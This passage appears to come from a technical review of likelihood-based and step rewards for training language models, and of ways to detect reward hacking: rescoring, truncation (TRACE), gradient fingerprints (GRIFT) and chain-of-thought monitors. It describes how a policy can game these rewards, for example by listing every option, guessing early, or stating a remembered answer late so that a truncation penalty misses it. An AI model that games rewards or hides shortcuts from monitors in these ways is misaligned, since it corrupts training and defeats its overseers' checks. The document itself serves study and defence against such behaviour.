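| Likelihood after the complete chain | 60.5% | 49.8% |
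| Step reward only | 63.0% | 52.1% |
| Outcome and step rewards | 64.9% | 53.0% |
| Full method, with a supervised loss on correct responses | 65.1% | 59.0% |

On images, as on text, the step reward alone beat the whole-chain likelihood but not the outcome reward. Adding the step reward to the outcome reward gained 1.0 point on text but lost 1.2 points on images. The image version also scaled the rewards by how much the answer depended on the image, so the 1.2-point drop can't be attributed to the step reward alone. The full method's 4.8-point lead on images depends on the supervised loss, which adds 6.0 points there but only 0.2 on text.

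In separate runs on MATH, the outcome reward alone reached 58.0%, and combining it with step rewards reached 60.8%. The combined version also scored up to five equivalent forms of each answer and kept the best, which added 0.9 points in a test of the full method. Of the 2.8-point gap, the step reward therefore probably accounts for about two points, if the difference is not noise.

Wang, Wang and colleagues also compared several ways of turning a chain's scores into one number. They used one chain for each of the 84 problems in their test of answer likelihood and measured each number's rank correlation with sampled success rates. The best-so-far total and the plain total gain had almost the same correlation, 0.671 and 0.670, so most chains probably ended at or near their best score. A "clipped" sum of gains, apparently the sum of the positive ones, reached only 0.411. The final score without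 any subtraction did best, at 0.827, partly because it also reflects how easy the question is. Training compares chains for the same question, but the test had only one chain per problem, so it could not show which formula ranks such chains best.

They state that a mathematically invalid step can earn credit if it raises the answer's likelihood. The record rule affects how often a rise earns credit, but it doesn't check why the likelihood rose.

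### A chain that names every option

A multiple-choice question shows what the record rule prevents. Suppose the third of four options is correct, and a chain declares each option in turn to be the answer. The probability of the correct option starts at 0.25, then becomes 0.05, 0.05, 0.90 and 0.05 after the four declarations.

| Point in the chain | Probability of the correct option | Plain gain | Positive gains only | Best-so-far credit |
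|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.25 | | | |
| Names the first option | 0.05 | −1.61 | 0 | 0 |
| Names the second option | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Names the third option | 0.90 | 2.89 | 2.89 | 1.28 |
| Names the fourth option | 0.05 | −2.89 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | −1.61 | 2.89 | 1.28 |

Summing the positive gains gives the chain 2.89 nats for going through the list of options once, more than twice the reward for naming the correct option immediately. A second pass would add another 2.89. Best-so-far credit gives 1.28 nats for the first pass and nothing for later ones, but a chain that derives the third option and stops there gets the same 1.28.

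The next table groups this chain with three others and normalises the totals. The solver reaches the correct option by reasoning, the hedger leaves the probability at 0.25, and the fourth chain commits to a wrong option.

| Chain | Plain gains | Positive gains only | Best-so-far credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solver | 1.46 | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| Lists every option | −0.93 | 1.56 | 1.00 |
| Hedger | 0.40 | −0.88 | −1.00 |
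| Commits to a wrong option | −0.93 | −0.88 | −1.00 |

Rewarding only positive gains would make training favour the list over the solution. Best-so-far credit ranks the two equally. Plain gains rank the solution first and the list joint last, because the list loses its credit when it moves on to the wrong option. Best-so-far credit therefore fixes a problem caused by dropping negative gains, and for this chain the original formula, plain gains, works better. Plain gains still reward a list that stops on the correct option, whether the policy stopped there for a good reason or by luck.

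### A separate reward for the final answer

In addition to using the record rule, Wang, Wang and colleagues normalise the step total and the correctness of the final answer separately within each group before adding them. If they added the raw numbers instead, a wrong chain with a step total of 2.77 would score higher than a correct chain with a step total of 1.00 and a full point for its answer.

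If only the solver in the group above answers correctly, the normalised correctness rewards are +1.73 for the solver and −0.58 for the other three. The chain that lists every option still has a step reward of +1.00, but this adds only 0.01 to its total reward at the weights they used, 1 for outcomes and 0.01 for steps.

The protection disappears when no chain in the group answers correctly, because the correctness rewards then normalise to zero and the step reward alone determines which chain is reinforced. If the solver in the example had guessed wrong instead, the list would have received +1.73 and every other chain −0.58. With eight independent samples per group, a policy with a 10% success rate produces no correct chain in 43% of groups. At a 30% success rate, this falls to 6%.

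Yu and colleagues tried a similar combination on mathematics data, adding the normalised likelihood reward to a rule-based checker's reward. Compared with the checker alone, accuracy rose from 44.8% to 48.8% on TheoremQA but fell from 50.0% to 49.0% on Minerva. The likelihood reward adds distinctions among wrong answers, which might explain a gain, but these mixed results leave it unclear whether adding it helps.

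### Step rewards when every sample fails

*P2S* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues) uses the step reward only when every response in a group fails, because the outcome reward then gives no signal. If any response succeeds, the well-formatted responses receive their ordinary outcome reward. Badly formatted responses get −1 in either case.

Their step reward does not measure the reference answer directly, except at the last step. Before each update, the policy receives the question together with the reference answer and writes several candidate chains. The program discards badly formatted ones and keeps the candidate after which the policy gives the reference answer the highest likelihood. This becomes the reference chain. The program then cuts each ordinary chain into steps of equal length. A step earns credit if the text so far makes some remaining part of the reference chain more probable than it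 would be with that text masked out:

$$r_i = \max_t \big[\log p(c_t \mid x, s_1, \dots, s_i) - \log p(c_t \mid x, \text{mask})\big]$$

Here $c_t$ is the part of the reference chain from point *t* to its end. The last step instead earns the log-likelihood of the reference answer. The reward for the whole chain is a weighted average of the step rewards, with larger weights for later steps.

The policy is given the answer when it writes its own reference, as in Lee and colleagues' experiments, where chains that stated the answer early made poor training examples. Keeping the candidate with the highest answer likelihood could make this problem worse, because a chain that states the answer outright scores well.

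Taking the maximum over *t* gives the model another way to game the reward. The last part of the reference chain may be a line such as "so the answer is 72", and any earlier guess of 72 would make that line more probable. The guess would then earn credit without resembling the derivation. Zhong and colleagues do not test for this.

They trained 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models on reading-comprehension questions from DROP and on medical questions. Three language models judged the answers, and the accuracies below are averages of their judgements. On medical questions, the method reached 24.3% accuracy, compared with 22.9% for RLPR and 21.8% before training. The ablations used DROP.

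| Version | Accuracy on DROP |
|---|---|
| Full method | 70.7% |
| Step and outcome rewards added together | 69.9% |
| No step reward | 68.4% |
| Plain average of the steps | 68.0% |
| Reference chain chosen at random | 66.2% |

The step reward gained 2.3 points over none, but with a random reference chain it lost 2.2. Choosing the reference carefully therefore seems to matter more than restricting the step reward to failed groups, which gained only 0.8 points over adding the two rewards. Replacing the step weights with a plain average lost 2.7 points, which is harder to believe. Zhong and colleagues use a standard sigmoid curve for the weights, and if it takes the step number directly, the weights for five steps range only from 0.73 to 0.99. Averaging should give similar results with weights this close, so either the curve is scaled differently or differences of this size can arise between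 runs.

The formula also puts the step average and the formatting penalty on different scales. If a five-step chain gains nothing from its steps and the answer ends at a probability of 0.0001, the average is about −2. A badly formatted response gets −1, so it would rank higher. This is most likely on very hard questions, where all samples tend to fail and the step reward is in use.

### Token weights from a prompt that contains the answer

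*GeneralThinker* has no separate outcome reward. It distributes its whole-chain likelihood reward unevenly over the tokens. To set the weights, the policy recomputes the probability of each token in its chain with the reference answer added to the prompt. A token's weight depends on how much more probable it is there than under a frozen copy of the initial model prompted with only the question.

The first version of this formula simply added the token signal to the chain's normalised reward. This can turn a positive reward into a negative one for some tokens, and training became unstable. The final version limits extreme values and scales the signal by the size of the chain's reward:

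$$\hat A_t = \hat A + \lambda\,|\hat A|\,\omega_t, \qquad -1 \le \omega_t \le 1$$

$\hat A$ is the normalised reward for the chain, and $\omega_t$ is the token's relative weight. The best value of λ in the tests was 0.1. At that value, each token in a chain with a normalised reward of 1.34 receives between 1.21 and 1.47, so the token signal can change the size of the credit but not its sign.

The comparison with an outcome reward used the same data and training setup for every version. Seven benchmarks cover mathematics and science, and four cover general knowledge.

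| Reward | Mathematics and science | General |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 28.8% | 31.2% |
| Outcome | 31.5% | 34.6% |
| Answer likelihood | 31.5% | 36.4% |
| Answer likelihood, token signal without limits | 31.9% | 34.3% |
| Answer likelihood, token signal with both limits | 34.0% | 37.0% |

The plain likelihood reward did no better than the outcome reward on mathematics and science, but it gained 1.8 points on general questions. The limited token signal added 2.5 points on mathematics and science and 0.7 on general questions. More than half of the 2.5 points come from one benchmark, AMC23, where accuracy rose from 20% to 30%. That gain is probably four problems, since all the AMC23 scores are multiples of 2.5%, which fits a test of 40 problems.

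The token signal has the same weakness as the step gain. When the prompt contains the answer 72, the token that states 72 becomes easy to predict. If its probability is 0.80 with that prompt and 0.05 under the frozen copy, the signal is 2.77 nats, much larger than for most words in a derivation. *GeneralThinker* lists answer-revealing cues among its limitations.

The signal has a second bias because its two probabilities come from different weights. If training has raised a stock phrase's probability from 0.1 to 0.5 whatever the answer is, the phrase's tokens get a signal of 1.61 nats. Training would then favour the phrase further in chains with a positive reward. Using the current policy for both readings would remove this effect. The limits on the signal keep both biases small, since the signal can change a token's credit by at most 10% at the best λ.

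### Scoring the answer instead of the chain

The formulas so far ask how probable the reference answer is after a chain, whatever the policy then answers. Xiao, Xu and Cao (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Conditional Expectation Reward*, give the reward to the policy's own answer instead. An answer scores well if the chains that lead to it also make the reference answer probable. For an answer *y*, the reference answer *a* and *M* sampled chains, the reward is

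$$R(y) = \frac{\sum_{j=1}^{M} p(y \mid x, z_j)\,p(a \mid x, z_j)}{\sum_{j=1}^{M} p(y \mid x, z_j)}$$

This averages the reference answer's probability over the chains, giving more weight to chains that are more likely to produce *y*.

Suppose the reference answer is 8/5, and the policy writes two sound chains and two flawed ones.

| Answer | Probability after each sound chain | Probability after each flawed chain | Reward |
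|---|---|---|---|
| 8/5 | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.19 |
| 1.6 | 0.70 | 0.02 | 0.19 |
| 2 | 0.02 | 0.80 | 0.01 |

When the dataset's answer is 8/5, an answer of 1.6 earns the same reward because the same reasoning chains lead to both. Under an exact-match reward, 1.6 would earn nothing. Rewarding both equally handles the format problem without a list of equivalent answers.

The same mechanism can credit wrong answers. In an example from training, the correct count was 14 and the policy answered 14, 13 and 94, which received rewards of 0.752, 0.313 and 0.00004. Xiao and colleagues attribute the reward for 13 to its closeness to 14. The formula doesn't measure numerical distance, so 13 must have scored well because chains that lead to 13 also give 14 some probability, as they would after an off-by-one error. That may be useful as partial credit, but if the other samples are worse, training reinforces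 the answer 13.

They prove that the average of this reward equals the policy's exact-match success rate at the current weights. But they detach the score, so the updates can differ from those of an exact-match reward, which never reinforces 13.

The method removes the direct benefit of naming the reference answer in the chain and then answering something else. But like an outcome reward, it gives identical answers to a question the same reward, so a chain with a miracle step earns as much as a sound derivation if both end in 14.

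Xiao and colleagues trained Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters and averaged accuracy over six benchmarks. Their optimiser, RLOO, subtracts the average reward of the other samples without dividing by the standard deviation.

| Reward | General data, 4 billion | General data, 8 billion | Mathematics data, 4 billion | Mathematics data, 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 46.5% | 49.5% | 40.5% | 44.7% |
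| Rule-based checker | 47.6% | 51.7% | 47.7% | 51.1% |
| VeriFree | 44.9% | 48.4% | 45.5% | 48.5% |
| Conditional expectation | 48.7% | 52.3% | 47.6% | 50.8% |
| Rule-based checker and conditional expectation | 49.0% | 52.5% | 48.2% | 51.4% |

The new reward beat VeriFree by 2.1 to 3.9 points in all four settings. It matched the rule-based checker on mathematics data and was up to 1.1 points better on general data. Averaging the two rewards gave the best result in every setting, by small margins.

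Varying the number of chains, *M*, is a more controlled test. With *M* = 1, the weights cancel and the formula reduces to the probability of the reference answer after one chain. Average accuracy for the 4-billion-parameter model was 46.4% with one chain, 47.7% with two and 48.7% with 16. Weighting over several chains therefore seems to add about two points. But every answer needs a score after every chain, and training took 67 hours with 16 chains, compared with 47 hours with one.

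### The same rise treated as a leak

*One Refiner to Unlock Them All* penalises nearly the same quantity that answer-likelihood scoring rewards, to discourage rewritten questions that give away the answer. It divides the perplexity of the reference answer after the original question *x* by its perplexity after the rewritten question *x′*. If this ratio exceeds a threshold, the rewriting model loses a fixed amount of reward.

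Apart from a small constant in the denominator, that ratio is the exponential of a gain in log-likelihood per answer token:

$$\frac{\text{perplexity of } a \text{ after } x}{\text{perplexity of } a \text{ after } x'} = e^{(\ell(x') - \ell(x))/n}$$

If a rewrite raises the probability of a one-token answer from 0.05 to 0.80, the perplexity falls from 20 to 1.25, a ratio of 16. The natural logarithm of that ratio is 2.77, which equals the step reward for an opening guess that makes the same change in probability.

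A step-reward method could borrow the threshold and give no credit to any single step whose gain exceeds it. With a threshold of 8, or 2.08 nats, an opening guess with a gain of 2.77 nats would earn nothing, while the sound three-step derivation, with gains of 0.69, 1.39 and 0.69, would keep all its credit. But this rule would also withhold credit from sound steps with large gains, such as writing down the product of 24 × 3, and a policy could get around it by revealing the answer in two parts with gains of 1.39 nats each.

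## How can one tell whether reasoning or only the score has improved?

When a model scores its own reasoning, the reward curve shows only the combined effect of changes in the text and drift in the scorer. Several checks can separate the two or catch text that exploits the scorer. Most need only saved reasoning chains and *checkpoints* (copies of the model's weights from different points in training).

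### The rescoring test

One test is to have an early and a late checkpoint each write reasoning chains for the same questions, then score both sets of chains with both checkpoints. The table gives invented averages of the reference answer's log-likelihood, in nats.

| | Early checkpoint scores | Late checkpoint scores |
|---|---|---|
| Early chains | −2.0 | −0.9 |
| Late chains | −1.8 | −0.6 |

Under self-scoring, the reward rises from −2.0 to −0.6, a gain of 1.4 nats. Changing the chains and the scorer one at a time shows how much each contributes. Replacing the early chains with the late ones, while keeping the early scorer, raises the score from −2.0 to −1.8, so the change in the chains accounts for 0.2 nats. Switching to the late scorer then raises it to −0.6, so scorer drift accounts for the other 1.2.

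In the other order, changing the scorer first raises the score from −2.0 to −0.9, and changing the text then raises it to −0.6, so the text accounts for 0.3 nats and drift for 1.1. Drift explains about 80% or more of the gain in both orders.

The order matters because the late chains help the late scorer more than they help the early one, by 0.3 nats against 0.2. The extra 0.1 is an *interaction*, which appears only when late chains meet the late scorer:

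$$-0.6 - (-0.9) - (-1.8) + (-2.0) = 0.1$$

Neither change produces the interaction alone, so whichever change comes last is credited with it. Averaging the two orders gives 0.25 for the text and 1.15 for drift. This averaging is reasonable when the interaction is small.

When text and scorer interact strongly, the order in which they are changed can reverse the conclusion. In the earlier example of compact notation, which the initial model could not use, changing the text first makes the text appear to lower the score by 0.98 nats and drift appear to raise it by 1.10. Changing the scorer first gives no drift and a gain of 0.12 nats from the text. The policy has learned both to write and to read the notation, which no split between text and scorer describes well, so it is better to report all four scores than one split.

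Memorisation tends to push the interaction the other way. Suppose the policy writes the sound chain 60% of the time instead of 50%, while the answer's probability after the filler rises from 0.2 to 0.5. The better mix of chains raises the score by 0.14 nats under the early scorer but by only 0.05 under the late one.

The drift part can include a real skill, because the late checkpoint may be better at finishing a calculation from the same partial chain. Two controls help interpret it. One is to run the test on new questions as well as training questions, since memorised answers raise the scores only on the training questions. The other is to score the reference answer after a chain written for a different question. If that score rises too, the scorer has become more inclined to give the answer whatever the chain contains.

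The test takes little compute. Wang, Wang and colleagues count roughly one likelihood evaluation per step of each chain when they use step rewards for training. At that rate, testing all four combinations on 1,000 questions, with eight five-step chains per question, takes 160,000 evaluations plus the starting scores. Scoring only complete chains takes 32,000.

The rescoring test does not detect text exploits. An opening guess raises the score under both checkpoints, so the test counts it as an improvement in the text.

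No published study of an answer-likelihood reward appears to run all four combinations. Viteri and colleagues come closest, because their reward is the trained model's score for its own chain minus the initial model's score for its own chain. In the table, the difference between those two entries (bottom-right and top-left) is the total gain of 1.4 nats, but it doesn't show how much of the gain comes from the new chains and how much from the change in the scorer.

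### How early the answer is available

A policy that relies on a shortcut may be able to answer long before its chain ends. In *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025) test for this with a method called TRACE. They cut a chain at several points, close the reasoning, and make the model answer at once. For mathematics, they sample five answers at each cut and record the share that earns the reward. They plot this share against the percentage of the chain kept, and the area under the curve is the chain's score. A large area means that the model could earn the reward from early in the chain.

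If only the reference answer earns the reward, the expected share at each cut equals the answer probability. The truncation test therefore uses almost the same numbers as a self-scored step reward, and a training program that computes step gains already computes them. The table applies the test to the four text-exploit chains from earlier, assuming steps of equal length, and adds a sound chain for an easy question.

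| Chain | Answer probability at 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% | Area |
|---|---|---|
| Sound derivation | 0.05, 0.10, 0.40, 0.80, 0.84 | 0.44 |
| Correct guess in the first step | 0.05, 0.80, 0.80, 0.80, 0.80 | 0.71 |
| Four candidates, then a choice | 0.05, 0.20, 0.20, 0.20, 0.80 | 0.26 |
| Confused work, then a remembered answer | 0.05, 0.05, 0.05, 0.80, 0.80 | 0.33 |
| Sound derivation, easy question | 0.70, 0.80, 0.80, 0.84, 0.84 | 0.80 |

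With a threshold of 0.5, the test would catch the early guess but miss the list of candidates and the remembered answer, which both score below the sound derivation. It would also wrongly flag the sound chain for the easy question, because the model could give the answer almost from the start. The area is much more informative on a question the model could not answer before training.

Wang, Joshi and colleagues tested the method on models they had deliberately trained in flawed environments. In one mathematics environment, the prompt contained the correct answer disguised as a problem number. In another, the checking program accepted any negative number. In the coding environments, the prompt included the solution or the checker accepted any program containing the keyword "else". To label responses in the environments where the prompt contained the answer, the researchers replaced that answer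 with a wrong one and classed a response as a hack if the model then failed.

TRACE had higher F1 scores than a *chain-of-thought monitor*, a language model that reads the chain and judges whether it is cheating. F1 combines the share of flagged responses that are real hacks with the share of real hacks that are flagged, and a perfect detector scores 1. For a 3-billion-parameter model trained on mathematics problems with hidden answers, TRACE came close to 1, while a 72-billion-parameter monitor levelled off near 0.7. On code, TRACE reached about 0.6, while the monitor stayed below 0.1 because the chains looked like reasonable explanations of the copied solution.

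The test still worked when only part of the training data was flawed. When about a quarter of the mathematics data contained hidden answers, or a lenient checker graded half of it, TRACE exceeded 0.8 soon after the model learned to exploit the flaw. Chain length and KL divergence from the initial model changed similarly in honest and hacking models, so neither was a useful warning of hacking.

These models trained with outcome rewards, so the results carry over to likelihood rewards only by inference. The most similar exploit would be a policy that knows the answer and writes a justification afterwards. The test also has several limits of its own:

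- The threshold is the initial policy's average area. If that policy already exploits a hint, the threshold is too high.
- Training can make a model write long chains for questions that it could answer quickly, which raises the area without any cheating. Wang, Joshi and colleagues suggest measuring this effect on clean questions.
- On multiple-choice questions and some puzzles, models relied less on their chains, probably because they could guess from the options.
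- One small coding model skipped its chain altogether, which left nothing to truncate. The same would happen with the collapsed chains that Kwiatkowski and colleagues saw on proofs.

Memorisation can also raise the area, because the current policy answers from the truncated chains. Having the early checkpoint answer from the same chains would help to show whether the answer came from the text or the weights.

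### Gradient fingerprints

Truncation depends on when the answer becomes available, so it can miss a policy that guesses late. In *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints*, Wang, Pham and colleagues (2026) instead use a method called GRIFT, which computes the gradient that would make the model more likely to write a given response to a question. They hypothesise that copying or guessing an answer leaves a different pattern in this gradient than working it out does, even if the chains read alike.

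The full gradient has as many numbers as the model has weights. The method therefore adds small trainable matrices to the five layers where the model's internal representation changes most, calculates the gradient only for those matrices, and compresses it to a fingerprint of 1,024 numbers. A clustering algorithm sorts the fingerprints into two groups. Someone then reads 16 typical responses from each group and decides which group contains the hacks. In the experiments, a strong language model did this.

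Besides the hidden-answer environments, they studied an unplanted flaw in AR-LSAT, a set of multiple-choice logic questions. A model can earn the reward by picking the right option after faulty reasoning. During training with an outcome reward, accuracy rose sharply on the training questions but stagnated or fluctuated on the test questions. By step 30, the share of reward hacking had reached 78.3%, according to GPT-5, which judged whether the reasoning supported the answer.

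Step rewards can also reinforce lucky guesses, but whether the same gap between training and test accuracy would appear under them is untested.

On AR-LSAT, the fingerprints reached an F1 score of about 0.8, compared with about 0.6 for truncation and 0.4 for a monitor. GPT-5 supplied the labels and a later model of the same family labelled the groups, so shared biases may have inflated the agreement. On mathematics problems with hidden answers, the labels came from changing the hint, which is a stronger test. There the fingerprints worked better than truncation early in training, with an F1 score of 0.77 at step 5, but their score fell to 0.16 at step 20, when more than 90% of the responses were hacks. The algorithm always splits the responses into two groups, and by then few responses that weren't hacks remained to form the second group.

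Wang, Pham and colleagues also used the method to select training data. They sampled responses with correct answers from a partly trained model, removed the suspected hacks, and trained the model on the rest. The table gives accuracy on the 230 AR-LSAT test questions.

| Version of the model | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| Partly trained model | 45.6% |
| Further training with the outcome reward | 44.3% |
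| Training on a random selection of correct responses | 48.3% |
| Training on responses selected by truncation | 50.4% |
| Training on responses selected by fingerprints | 53.5% |

Fingerprints beat truncation by 3.1 points, or seven questions, so it is uncertain which method is better. Their 5.2-point gain over random selection is stronger evidence that the fingerprints carried useful information.

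The method takes a reported average of 2.82 minutes per response, so checking 1,000 responses one after another would take 47 hours. It also compares responses under a single set of weights, so it cannot show how much the scorer has drifted between checkpoints.

### Reward against accuracy on new questions

The simplest check is to plot the reward next to accuracy on questions the policy has not trained on. If the reward keeps rising while accuracy stays flat, drift or an exploit has probably produced the extra reward, but the gap does not show which. Accuracy on the training questions helps a little to identify the cause. Memorisation raises it along with the reward, whereas a change in calibration can raise the average log-likelihood without changing how often the policy is right.

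Detecting small changes in accuracy requires a large test set. At 60% accuracy on 500 questions, the standard error is about 2.2 points, so a two-point gain between checkpoints could easily be due to chance.

The new questions must also be free of the flaw that the policy learned to exploit. One of Wang, Pham and colleagues' models, trained with hidden answers, got 67.9% of the mathematics test questions right when the prompt contained the correct hint. It scored 5.7% on a stricter measure that requires a correct answer both when the hint is right and when it is wrong, compared with 48.4% for a model trained on clean prompts.

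Accuracy can rise while the reasoning gets worse. In *Aligning Thoughts with Answers*, Sun, Kao and colleagues (2026) trained a model to find the object in a photograph that suits a stated purpose, such as holding soapy water. The model wrote its reasoning and then drew a box around the object, and the reward depended mainly on how well the box overlapped the correct one. Training improved the boxes, but in 15.8% of the newly correct cases the reasoning pointed to a different object, 2.4 times the rate before this training.

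Sun and colleagues' remedy adds an answer-likelihood reward, which discourages reasoning about the wrong object but is open to the text exploits described earlier.

### Greedy against sampled accuracy

Comparing greedy and sampled accuracy on the same saved chains shows whether training has changed which answers the model ranks highest or only the spread of its probabilities. Kwiatkowski and colleagues used this comparison as part of their evidence that calibration changed after training with log-probability rewards.

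If answer likelihood rises while sampled accuracy falls and greedy accuracy stays flat, this suggests that the scorer has spread its probability more evenly across answers. If both accuracies rise on training questions but not on new ones, memorisation is the more likely cause. Comparing the two accuracies does not reveal text exploits, because a chain that states the correct answer raises both.

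### Scoring by an unrelated model

Another way to hold the scorer fixed is to have a model from a different family score the saved chains. If the policy's own score rises by 1.4 nats and the unrelated model's score barely moves, the policy's text has probably not improved much, though it may also be text that the other model cannot use, as with the compact notation. A rise under both models, as in the cross-model tests of Viteri and colleagues, is evidence that the gain is not purely drift.

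*Likelihood scoring for continuations of mathematical text* (Ranard, 2026) develops this kind of scoring as a benchmark, without reinforcement learning. A model reads a physics or mathematics paper up to the middle of an equation and writes a forecast of the rest. A separate scorer then computes how probable the true ending is, with and without the forecast. The benchmark has 1,363 equations from 138 recent papers.

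Ranard used two scorers from unrelated developers, Qwen3-8B and Kimi K2.6, which has about a trillion parameters. Forecasts from GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and the smaller GPT-5.4 nano all beat a control that gave the scorer extra text from the paper instead of a forecast. For each model, more reasoning effort raised the average score under both scorers. Because two such different scorers agreed, a quirk of one of them is unlikely to explain the results.

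Another control addresses drift more directly. Ranard fine-tuned the Qwen scorer to predict equation endings from ordinary context with no forecast, and tested it on papers outside its training set. This measures how much the score can rise from changing the scorer alone. Forecasts from GPT-5.5 raised the score more than this tuning did. Forecasts from GPT-5.4 nano also raised it, but no more than the tuning did.

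The comparison has a gap that would matter in training, because a policy could write text that contains useful information and also steers one particular scorer. Ranard did not search for such text. The comparison has a more basic limit when the text states the answer. Writing the true ending is the goal in the benchmark, so it should score highest, but an answer stated in a reasoning chain may be a guess.

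Ranard also found that a few very improbable tokens could dominate an average log-likelihood, so the benchmark scores any token below −2 nats as −2. The same limit is useful in a rescoring test. Suppose a ten-token answer has nine tokens at −0.1 and one at −12. If drift raises the lowest token to −5, the average rises by 0.7 nats, although the whole answer remains very improbable. With the limit, the average does not change. Reporting the average with and without the limit shows whether a gain comes from a few tokens that were previously very improbable.

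### Comparing the checks

| Check | Scorer drift | Text exploits | Likely false reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rescoring with two checkpoints | Measures its size | Counts them as better text | Treats better use of the same chain as drift |
| Truncation | Detects some memorised answers | Detects early answers, misses late ones | Flags easy questions |
| Gradient fingerprints | Does not measure it | Can detect copied answers and guesses | Fails when nearly all responses are hacks |
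| Reward against accuracy on new questions | Detects it if accuracy stays flat | Misses those that still give correct answers | Mistakes chance variation for progress |
| Greedy against sampled accuracy | Detects spreading or sharpening of probabilities | Does not detect them | Treats memorisation as better answers if the test uses training questions |
| Unrelated scorer | Detects it if only the policy's score rises | Misses those that work on any model | Undervalues text that only the policy can use |

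Accuracy on new questions is a natural first check, because most training runs already measure it. If accuracy lags behind the reward, rescoring with an early checkpoint can show how much of the extra reward is drift. If accuracy keeps pace, truncation and the answer-first rate can identify chains to read for signs of guessing. The developer has to save the early checkpoint before any problem appears, because rescoring is impossible without it.

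Adding one of these checks to the reward could make it useless as a check. Wang, Joshi and colleagues considered penalising chains with a high truncation score, but they expect a model would learn to keep the shortcut and hide it until the chain is complete, though they did not test this. In the truncation table, the remembered answer already gets a lower area than the sound derivation, so a policy could avoid the penalty just by stating the remembered answer later in the chain.
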